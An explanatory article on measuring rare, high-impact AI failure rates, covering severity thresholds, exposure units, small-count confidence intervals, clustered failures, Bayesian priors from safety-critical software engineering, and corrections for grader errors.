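# Tail error rates for rare, high-impact AI failures, and whether they hold under distribution shift

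## What a tail error rate measures

A tail error rate is the share of uses in which an AI system has a failure that meets a severity threshold the evaluator set in advance. An example is three serious failures per 100,000 conversations. The "tail" is the far end of the range of outcomes, where failures are rare and severe. These rates matter mainly because deployed systems are used far more than they are tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets for language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in the test can still happen daily in use.

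Two hypothetical assistants each handle 100,000 refund conversations for an airline. Assistant A gets 97.0% of them right and assistant B 96.9%. Most of the mistakes are about $10 each, but A wrongly pays out $1,000 or more in 30 conversations, and B does so in 3. A is slightly more accurate, but its serious failures are ten times as frequent. Accuracy barely reflects this difference because it counts every mistake equally. A's 30 costly payouts make up 1% of its 3,000 mistakes, and removing them all would raise its accuracy from 97.00% to 97.03%. A test of 1,000 conversations would help little, because it has a 74% chance of containing no serious failure by A and a 97% chance of containing none by B.

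Researchers have measured such gaps, though the clearest is smaller than tenfold. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models on school arithmetic problems, swapping the names and numbers to make roughly 100,000 variants of each problem. On one problem, when the majority vote over 16 attempts was taken as the answer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of variants and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.0614%. Both models were more than 99.9% accurate, but the Qwen model failed 2.4 times as often. Any wrong final answer counted as a failure, however slight the error, so the result concerns rare errors rather than severe ones.

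### Severity, threshold and distribution

To compute a tail error rate, a grader (a person, a program or another model) first gives each outcome a severity score S, a number that rises with the harm done. For the refund assistants it could be the number of dollars by which the payout is wrong. The severity threshold, written τ (tau), is the score from which an outcome counts as a tail failure. The tail error rate is then the exceedance probability

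P(S ≥ τ),

the chance that a randomly drawn use scores τ or higher. Moving τ can reverse a comparison. With τ at one cent, A fails in 3,000 conversations and B in 3,100; with τ at $1,000, the counts are 30 and 3. An evaluator who picks τ after seeing the results can therefore pick the winner.

A "randomly drawn" input also has to come from some distribution. The test distribution is the mix of inputs on which someone evaluates the system, the deployment distribution is the mix it receives in use, and any difference between them is distribution shift. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, treat the tail as a joint property of the model, the severity measure and the input distribution. In one of their experiments, they measured severity by the length of a model's response, since runaway responses waste computing power, and built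 artificial prompts from the vocabulary of a second "surrogate" model. Their estimates varied substantially with the choice of surrogate, and they warn against using these estimates to judge how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The same caution applies to any tail error rate quoted without its input distribution.

Comparisons between systems use the relative change, which is one system's tail error rate divided by another's on the same distribution. For B against A, it is 3/30, or 0.1, meaning that B fails one-tenth as often as A on the test distribution. The ratio may be different in deployment, where the inputs on which B does better may be more or less common.

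### The exposure unit

A tail error rate also needs a unit of exposure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For a chatbot, the unit might be a reply, a conversation or a week of one person's use.

Suppose each refund conversation has ten replies, and each serious failure is one bad reply. B's 3 failures per 100,000 conversations are then 3 per million replies. At a million conversations a day, B would have 30 failures a day, or about 11,000 a year. This conversion between rates is wrong when bad replies cluster in the same conversation. If a conversation that goes wrong contains four bad replies on average, the per-reply rate is 12 per million, and multiplying that by ten overstates the per-conversation rate fourfold.

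The choice of unit can affect even the relative change. If B settles a refund in five replies where A needs ten, and each failure involves one bad reply, B's rate is 6 per million replies against A's 30. The relative change is then 0.2 instead of 0.1, although customers fare exactly as before. This is a reason to use a unit that matches the harm and does not vary with the system's style, which for a refund desk is the conversation.

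A low rate per use says little about a long run of uses until one works out the chance of at least one failure in n of them. If each use fails independently with probability p, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For B, with p = 0.00003, the probability of at least one failure is 3% over 1,000 conversations, 26% over 10,000 and 95% over 100,000. Over a million, a failure is practically certain. Jones and colleagues calculate what they call the aggregate risk with a more general form, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where each query i has its own probability pᵢ. Both formulas assume that failures are independent. If a single faulty policy update causes a batch of bad refunds in one afternoon, the yearly total may be the same even though most days have no failures.

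### Other ways to measure a tail

A tail error rate doesn't measure how far a failure exceeds the threshold. If each of A's 30 serious mistakes costs $1,000 and each of B's three costs $50,000, B's rate is still a tenth of A's, but its serious mistakes cost five times as much in total.

An extreme quantile instead fixes the share of cases, such as the worst one in 10,000, and gives the level at which that share begins. In 100,000 conversations, that is the cost of the tenth-costliest, which is $1,000 for A and $10 for B. Extreme quantiles are also used to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test of limited size. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance also known as expected shortfall, is the mean of the cases at or beyond such a quantile. Over the ten costliest conversations, it is $1,000 for A and about $15,000 for B.

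On the same data, B looks better by the rate and the quantile, while A looks better by conditional value at risk. An insurer would want conditional value at risk. However, three conversations determine nearly all of B's value on that measure, and it requires severity scores that can sensibly be averaged, such as dollar amounts but not grades from "low" to "high". Reporting the tail error rate at several thresholds recovers part of the same information. At $50,000, for example, the counts are 0 for A and 3 for B.

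Two other measures apply to repeated attempts at the same task. Worst-of-k measures how bad the worst of k attempts is or, with pass-or-fail grading, the chance that at least one fails. All-of-k success, usually written pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed, which is what a user who depends on the system every day cares about. Evaluators estimate pass^k as C(c, k)/C(n, k) from n recorded runs with c successes. This is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs.

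*AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in simulation, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and so has a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%. It describes this as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, but if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The estimator is correct on average, but it varies widely when k (here 8) is close to the number of runs, n (here 10). Nine successes in ten would have given 20%, and ten would have given 100%. Pass^k also counts a clumsy reply and a $50,000 error as equal failures, so it cannot stand in for a tail error rate.

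### Two sources of rarity

A failure can be rare because the inputs that trigger it are rare, or because ordinary inputs trigger it only once in a great many samples. The second case arises because language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a harmful one the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given input produces the failure its elicitation probability. The tail error rate is the average elicitation probability over the input distribution, so it doesn't distinguish between the two cases. A rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that one input in 100,000 fails every time, or that every input has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing.

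A test that runs each input once cannot show whether a failure is confined to particular inputs or spread over all of them. If it is confined to particular inputs, retrying does not help users who send those inputs, other users are safe however often they ask, and the failure rate rises when those inputs become more common. If it is spread over all inputs, a retry or a majority vote nearly eliminates it, but someone who submits the same harmless-looking prompt 100,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once.

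Kim and colleagues found that failures were heavily concentrated on particular inputs. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one printed example, the model calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. In another problem, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred with a single value, one cup of water, which prompted an unrequested unit conversion. Part of this concentration comes from the method, because a majority vote filters out scattered errors, and the concentration grew as the number of votes rose. Jones and colleagues, who sampled repeatedly without voting, also saw scattered failures. Many queries had elicitation probabilities above zero but under 1%, including attempts to extract dangerous instructions, which the model refused nearly every time.

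Real systems fail consistently on some tasks and intermittently on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third and varied on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, which is too few to distinguish "never" from "seldom".

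### The same model at two reliability levels

METR's headline measure, the time horizon, also depends on the reliability required. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a given probability. METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds where it crosses 50% or 80%.

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. METR gave only a lower bound because it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks, in which only 31 of 228 would take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). At 80% success the horizon was about three hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) reports 3 hours 6 minutes, third-hand, while *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology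 writer Ramez Naam, puts it at 4 hours. The drop was proportionally larger for Claude Opus 4.5, half a year earlier. Its horizon fell from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, then a record, to 27 minutes at 80%, which was about the level of older models according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. Addressing the question generally, METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend over time to look similar at higher success rates, since the 50% and 80% trends do, but that doesn't establish how long the 99% horizon is. As a rough illustration, a logistic curve in the logarithm of task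 length that passes through 16 hours at 50% and three to four hours at 80% reaches 99% between about four and ten minutes. Even 99% success means 1,000 failures per 100,000 attempts, which is over thirty times assistant A's rate of serious failures.

The time horizon depends on the tasks as well as the required success rate. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real internal work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after his own adjustment, and nine minutes for Google, though these figures are for different models from Mythos. METR has since revised its measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

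### Severe failures in reports on agents

Time horizons count every failure alike. Recent work on agents, AI systems that act through tools such as databases and payment systems, has begun to report severity separately. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and scored how often an agent broke a rule, for instance by refunding the wrong amount, apart from how bad the violations were, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. Their safety score combines the two:

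1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation),

where E(severity | violation) is the average severity among the runs that broke a rule. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average because safety violations are "a *tail phenomenon*" that averaging would obscure. The product has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of runs and an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of runs both score 0.99, so a reader needs the two components, which the paper also gives. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) follows this line for banks and similar firms: it asks for the frequency and severity of errors, rejects a composite score and wants minimum acceptable results set before testing begins.

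On customer-service tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke rules markedly less often and that high-severity violations were rare. But the test was too small to show much about how rare they were. It had 26 tasks with five ordinary runs each, or 130 runs per model. At assistant A's rate, only about one test of that size in 26 would contain a serious failure.

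## Counting failures directly

The most direct way to measure a tail error rate is to run the system on random inputs from the test distribution and count the failures. When failures are rare, the count is often zero. A zero count limits how high the rate can plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

### No failures in n trials

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of a clean test, meaning no failures in n trials, is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is down to 5%:

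(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) apply the rule to about 100,000 responses they generated from public chat data. With that many responses, a failure with a true rate of 0.003%, the same as assistant B's, has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Finding no failures in 130 runs, the number Rabanser and colleagues used for each model, would only put the rate below 2.3%.

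The 95% confidence level means that, whatever the true failure rate is, at most 5% of tests would give a bound below it. The probability that a particular system's failure rate is below its bound is a different quantity, which also depends on what was known before the test.

The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the target rate. The last column below assumes a team can run and grade 10,000 trials a day.

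| Rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Time for a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7 hours |
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 3 days |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 1 month |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 10 months |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 47 million | 8 years |
| 10^-8 | 300 million | 470 million | 82 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 820 years |

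A single failure raises the number of trials required by more than half. A system's true failure rate must also be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing without a failure. For example, supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without a failure. A system with half that rate would pass only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about one-thirteenth of the claimed rate.

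### Intervals for small counts

When there are some failures, the evaluator can give an interval with a lower and an upper limit. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval contains every failure rate that is reasonably consistent with the count. If X is the number of failures in n trials and the evaluator saw k, the upper limit is the rate at which P(X ≤ k) is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which P(X ≥ k) is 2.5%. At least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate, whatever it is, but this guarantee makes them somewhat wider than necessary.

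The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a standard prior for the rate, Beta(½, ½), updates it with the data to Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), and takes the middle 95% of the result. The normal approximation is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for a rare failure is about k ± 1.96√k failures.

| Failures in 100,000 trials | Exact interval, per 100,000 | Jeffreys interval | Normal approximation |
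|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0.0 to 2.5 | 0 to 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0.8 to 8.0 | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 5.1 to 17.7 | 3.8 to 16.2 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 20.7 to 42.2 | 19.3 to 40.7 |

(The exact limit for zero failures is 3.7 here instead of 3.0 because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper limit.)

The three methods nearly agree when a test finds 30 failures. With three failures, the normal approximation's interval includes impossible negative rates, and with none, it implies that the rate is certainly zero. If a test should produce three failures on average, the normal interval misses the true rate about 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Nearly all of these misses make the system look safer than it is, because they occur when the test happens to produce one failure or none.

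The Jeffreys prior also gives a point estimate, (k + ½)/(n + 1), which is never zero. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses it so that one rate can be divided by another even when a count is zero. For no failures in 100,000 trials, it gives about 0.5 per 100,000, while the older Laplace rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2), gives about 1 per 100,000. When there are no failures, the choice between these rules therefore changes the estimate, and any ratio built on it, by a factor of two.

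### Comparing two systems

It takes much more data to show that one system fails less often than another. Suppose the old version of an assistant has 20 serious failures in 100,000 trials and the new version has 10 in the same number. The ratio of the new failure rate to the old is 0.5. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of this ratio is approximately √(1/20 + 1/10), or 0.387. Dividing and multiplying 0.5 by e^(1.96 × 0.387), or 2.14, gives a 95% interval of 0.23 to 1.07. The new version may have cut serious failures by about three quarters, or it may have increased them by 7%.

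An exact calculation leads to the same conclusion. If the two versions had equal rates, each of the 30 failures would be equally likely to come from either one, as in 30 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would then happen about 10% of the time.

The evaluator might want an 80% chance of detecting the halving (80% "power") with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. If the true rates are p₁ = 20 and p₂ = 10 per 100,000, the number of trials for each version is approximately

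n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 235,000.

A test of that size would produce about 47 failures by the old version and 24 by the new one. For any halving, the formula reduces to about 47/p₁ trials per version. Showing that a single system's rate is below p₁ takes 3/p₁ trials without a failure, so comparing two versions takes about 31 times as many trials in total. To detect a halving of assistant B's rate of 3 per 100,000, an evaluator would need about 1.6 million trials per version.

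Larger differences take fewer trials to detect. In 100,000 trials each, Assistant A failed 30 times and B failed 3 times. The ratio of B's failure rate to A's is 0.1, with an interval of about 0.03 to 0.33, so this many trials is more than enough to show that B fails less often.

Running both versions on the same inputs can also help. If the old version fails on 20 inputs and the new version fails on 10 of those and no others, the results differ on 10 inputs, and the old version failed on all 10. A split this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time if the versions were equally good. Using the same inputs doesn't help if the two sets of failures don't overlap.

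### Failure types nobody has listed

These calculations assume that the evaluator knows which failures to count. A new model may also fail in ways nobody has listed, and an audit can find such a failure type only if it occurs often enough in the sample. Williams and colleagues calculated the required frequency for an audit of about 700,000 sampled items of ChatGPT traffic with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

They assumed that the audit would find any new type with at least 10 occurrences in the sample, and that there would be no more than 10 new types. They accepted a 5% chance of missing one or more of them. Split evenly, that allows a 0.5% chance of missing each type. The total cannot exceed 5% even if the types tend to occur together, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The detection threshold θ is then the rate at which

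P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000) = 0.005.

The number of times a rare event occurs closely follows a Poisson distribution, and a Poisson count with a mean of 20 falls below 10 about 0.5% of the time. The threshold is therefore 20/700,000, or 2.9 per 100,000.

The rule of three would give 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample, almost seven times lower. Most of the gap comes from requiring 10 occurrences instead of one, which raises the expected number of occurrences needed from 3.0 to 15.7. Allowing for 10 types raises it to 20. If recognising a new type in the audit took 20 occurrences, the threshold would be 4.8 per 100,000.

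The least certain part of the calculation is how reliably the audit recognises a new type of failure. Williams and colleagues tested this in retrospect on one relatively common behaviour, which the audit would have caught, and they call the evidence limited. Even if the audit works as assumed, a failure type just under the threshold would occur about 28 times a day in a service with a million daily uses. Williams and colleagues also point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10%, and one appearance would still be far short of 10.

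### Failures that cluster

All the intervals above assume independent trials. Evaluators often run the same prompt many times or take several conversations from the same user, and sometimes one fault affects a whole batch of trials. In these cases, the number of trials overstates how much evidence there is.

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts 100 times each and sees no failures in the 100,000 outputs. If the chance of failure is the same for every prompt, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per 100,000. But if particular prompts fail every time and the rest never do, the 99 repeats of each prompt add no information. The test shows only that fewer than about 3 prompts in 1,000 cause the failure, so the bound is 100 times weaker. The arithmetic failures that Kim and colleagues found were closer to the second pattern.

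Including several conversations from the same user usually has a milder effect. Survey statisticians account for it by dividing the sample size by a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same user. With 10 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 100,000 conversations provide about as much information as 53,000 independent ones.

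When failures come in batches, the number of batches matters more than the number of failures. Twenty independent failures in 100,000 trials give an exact interval of 12 to 31 per 100,000. If those 20 came in five batches of four, the interval is about 6 to 47.

An evaluator who does not know the correlation can estimate its effect by resampling whole clusters. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of safety risks in AI agents, has 76 source tasks with several related cases each. Its 95% intervals come from 5,000 simulated repetitions of the test. Each repetition draws 76 tasks at random, with some drawn more than once, and keeps all the cases from a task together. This method, called a cluster bootstrap, is uninformative when the original test had no failures, because every repetition then has none either and the interval is again 0 to 0.

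Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe several reasons why failures cluster. A change in driving conditions can make a self-driving car commit a series of mistakes. The first failure can also corrupt a program's internal state, or similar inputs can arrive in a row and trigger the same fault. Their model has two unknown probabilities: the chance that an execution of the software fails, and Λ, the chance that it fails if the previous one did. If Λ is 0.75, failures come in runs of four on average. Because there are only a quarter as many runs as failures, a test is more likely to show no failures by luck, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 12/n.

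This kind of correction doesn't help if the common cause stayed the same throughout the test. If a faulty update affects one day in 100, a test run on a single day will miss it 99% of the time, even with a million conversations.

### The 1993 case against testing for very low rates

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power faced these limits long before language models existed, because they wanted much lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the aviation requirement of fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they argued that nobody could show that complex software met the requirement.

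Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar case the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 10^-9 probability of failure in a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so a single copy on test would take about 1.1 million years on average to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

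They then looked at ways to reduce the testing needed, such as extrapolating from the improvement seen as programmers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the first six bugs were removed. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

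Another way was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already run 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Rare joint failures are also hard to rule out by testing. In an example by Butler and Finelli, versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than independence would suggest, yet a 100-year test would most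 likely produce no joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the question through Bayesian statistics. They began with an observer who has no prior knowledge of the failure rate, which they represented by treating all rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the software will run for another t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

The chance that another period as long as the test will also pass without a failure is therefore only 50%. For even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failing, the observer must first see it do so for a billion hours.

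An observer with prior knowledge can conclude more from a test without failures, but mostly because of that knowledge. In one example, software must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it is tested for 1,000 hours. One prior that meets this requirement after a test without failures already gives the software a 46% chance of running that long, so the test adds only four percentage points.

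They saw two ways to respond. Regulators could certify software on other grounds, such as good engineering practice, and accept that this does not establish its failure rate. Or engineers could design the surrounding system so that it does not need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines followed the second approach, so safety-critical software was never assumed to have a failure probability below 10^-4 per demand. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing, though it acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

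These arguments do not rule out measuring rates such as 3 per 100,000. Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but are quick to test. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their 10^-9 target takes 1.3 years. A flight controller gets ten or more inputs a second, so it does not qualify. Chatbots are closer to the exception, because many copies can answer recorded prompts at once.

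In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and wrote that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as 10^-4, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They argued that with larger tests, the main doubt shifts to whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the "oracle", the mechanism that decides if an output is correct, can be trusted. For a language model, the oracle is the grader, and its mistakes can easily outnumber rare failures.

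### Adding evidence from before the test

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) accept that road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. But they argue that earlier analyses left out prior knowledge, which could help substantially if a car's design gives strong reasons to expect it to be safe. They use conservative Bayesian inference to include that knowledge. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution, which engineers can rarely justify. The conservative version requires only a few statements about the failure rate. It considers every prior that fits those statements and gives the lowest confidence that any of them would produce after the test.

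In the basic version, which Salako and Zhao review, the assessor wants to show that the failure rate is no higher than b. Before testing, the assessor has confidence θ (theta) that it meets a stricter engineering goal, ε (epsilon). The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, since among the unacceptable rates this is the one most likely to produce a clean test. After n trials with no failures, the confidence that the rate is acceptable is at least

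θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

Take b = 10^-4 and ε = 10^-5, and suppose the assessor wants 95% confidence. The number of clean trials depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three requires 30,000 clean trials. Prior confidence of 90% cuts that by nearly three quarters, but prior confidence of 50% doesn't reduce it at all. In the last row, the assessor already believed the conclusion before testing. The proportions are the same at lower rates. For b = 10^-9 and a goal ten times stricter, 90% prior confidence reduces the requirement from three billion clean trials to about 830 million. That is a factor of less than four, and the gap Littlewood and Strigini described was several orders of magnitude.

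Confidence that the software has no faults is a stronger kind of prior evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this to a new aircraft type with about 1,000 test flights. Those flights are too few to support a prediction for the type's whole life, but they may be enough for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure then becomes evidence for the next period.

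Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the software is free of faults, and it then completes the 1,000 test flights without a failure. Even under the least favourable prior, the chance that the next 1,000 flights will also be free of failures is at least 97%, and for the next 10,000 it is about 93%. For Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior knowledge, the chances are 50% and 9%. Salako (2025) derives worst-case probabilities of this type in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The same reasoning can guide a gradual release of self-driving cars, an approach that *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls "confidence bootstrapping".

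The calculation still assumes that the test resembles later use. If conditions change, the assessor needs a further assumption about how the old and new failure rates are related. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for self-driving cars. The example starts with 80% confidence in the engineering goal and 90% confidence in the further assumption, which is based on the new context having fewer adverse scenarios. After 200 clean scenarios in the new context, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old context raises it to about 90%. More of the old evidence would hardly raise it further, because the assumptions limit how high it can go.

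A long test without failures can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao show that this can happen when the assessor doubts that executions are independent and starts without enough confidence in the system. Even a system that meets its goal should fail now and then, so a very long run without failures makes it more plausible that failures come in rare, long bursts and that the test fell between two of them. A few scattered failures would be evidence against such bursts, so in some cases they leave the assessor more confident than a perfect record would.

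The hardest part is justifying θ. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) takes its prior evidence from a system's design and verification, which suits software with a precise specification. Language models usually have no specification that an engineer could check the network against, and confidence that a model has no faults is hard to defend when its predecessors are known to fail. A developer could cite those predecessors' record instead. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, ten successes in ten earlier products would justify 11/12, or 92%, confidence in the next one. But someone would first have to show that all ten met the target, which is the original problem again when the target rate is very low. The new product would also have to be similar enough to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity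 for software.

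## Correcting for grading mistakes

The intervals in the previous section don't account for grading mistakes. Graders miss some real failures and flag some good outputs. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of good outputs it flags.

Suppose a model fails in 1 of every 10,000 outputs, and a grader catches 90% of the failures but also flags 1 in 1,000 good outputs. In a million outputs, the grader flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 good outputs, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. If a new version of the model fails half as often, the grader flags 45 failures and still flags about 1,000 good outputs. The flagged rate falls by only about 4%, even though the true failure rate fell by 50%.

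The ten missed failures distort the estimate far less than the thousand false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the relative error of the raw flagged rate as approximately f/θ − (1 − s + f), where θ is the true rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. In the example, the first term is 10 and the second about 0.1, so the flagged rate is about 11 times the true rate. The paper partly defends the raw rate because experts who reviewed the false positives found that most were borderline and few were harmless, so a rising flagged rate still pointed to a worse experience for users. That makes the raw rate useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show how many outputs crossed the severity threshold.

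False alarms make up a growing share of flags as a product improves. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 model-based graders at MagicSchool, an education company, where a false-positive rate of 1% overwhelmed the analysts once real failures had become rare. One remedy was a panel of graders in which a single "pass" clears the output. If two graders each catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 good outputs, and their errors are independent, the panel catches 81% of failures and wrongly flags one good output in a million. The panel removes fewer false alarms if the graders tend to make the same mistakes, as the program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. MagicSchool also kept a set of severe cases that should always fail, to check that more lenient grading did not let them through.

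### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The flagged rate p consists of the failures the grader catches and the good outputs it wrongly flags:

p = sθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p − f)/(s − f),

or the flagged rate minus the false-positive rate, divided by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for screening tests. In the example it is (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), which recovers the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

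The correction works only if the evaluator knows f very precisely, because the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers. Suppose people check 10,000 good outputs and find that the grader flagged 10 of them. The exact interval for f is 48 to 184 per 100,000. With a flagged rate of 109 per 100,000, the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 68 per 100,000, although the true rate is 10. Checking 100,000 good outputs and finding 100 false flags would still leave a range of zero to 31. An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate much less. Using 80% instead of 90% would raise it from 10 to about 11.

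Calibration sets, the hand-labelled cases used to measure a grader's errors, can be far smaller than this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to correct a classifier that judged whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The classifier caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of the 94 others, which puts its false-positive rate between about 1% and 9%. That range is tolerable when measuring something common but useless when measuring a failure rate near 1 in 10,000.

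Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derived a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both of the grader's error rates. They also worked out when a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than counting failures directly in the same hand labels. The grader's advantage is greatest when about half the outputs fail. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a sensitivity of 90%, the grader is more precise only if its false-positive rate is below about 7 in 100,000, even if it can process unlimited outputs. Their rule for dividing the hand labels would put about 99% of them on good outputs in the running example, because the false-positive rate needs the more precise estimate.

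They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Over 100 random splits of the data, the 95% intervals contained each model's true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and none of the seven graders they examined was accurate enough to improve on hand labels alone.

An evaluator who only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit α can adjust the limit instead of correcting the estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) compares the flagged rate with f + (s − f)α. In the example, a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 becomes 109 flags per 100,000, and a model that never failed would produce 100. The decision therefore depends on a difference of nine flags per 100,000, and it depends on f as heavily as the corrected estimate does.

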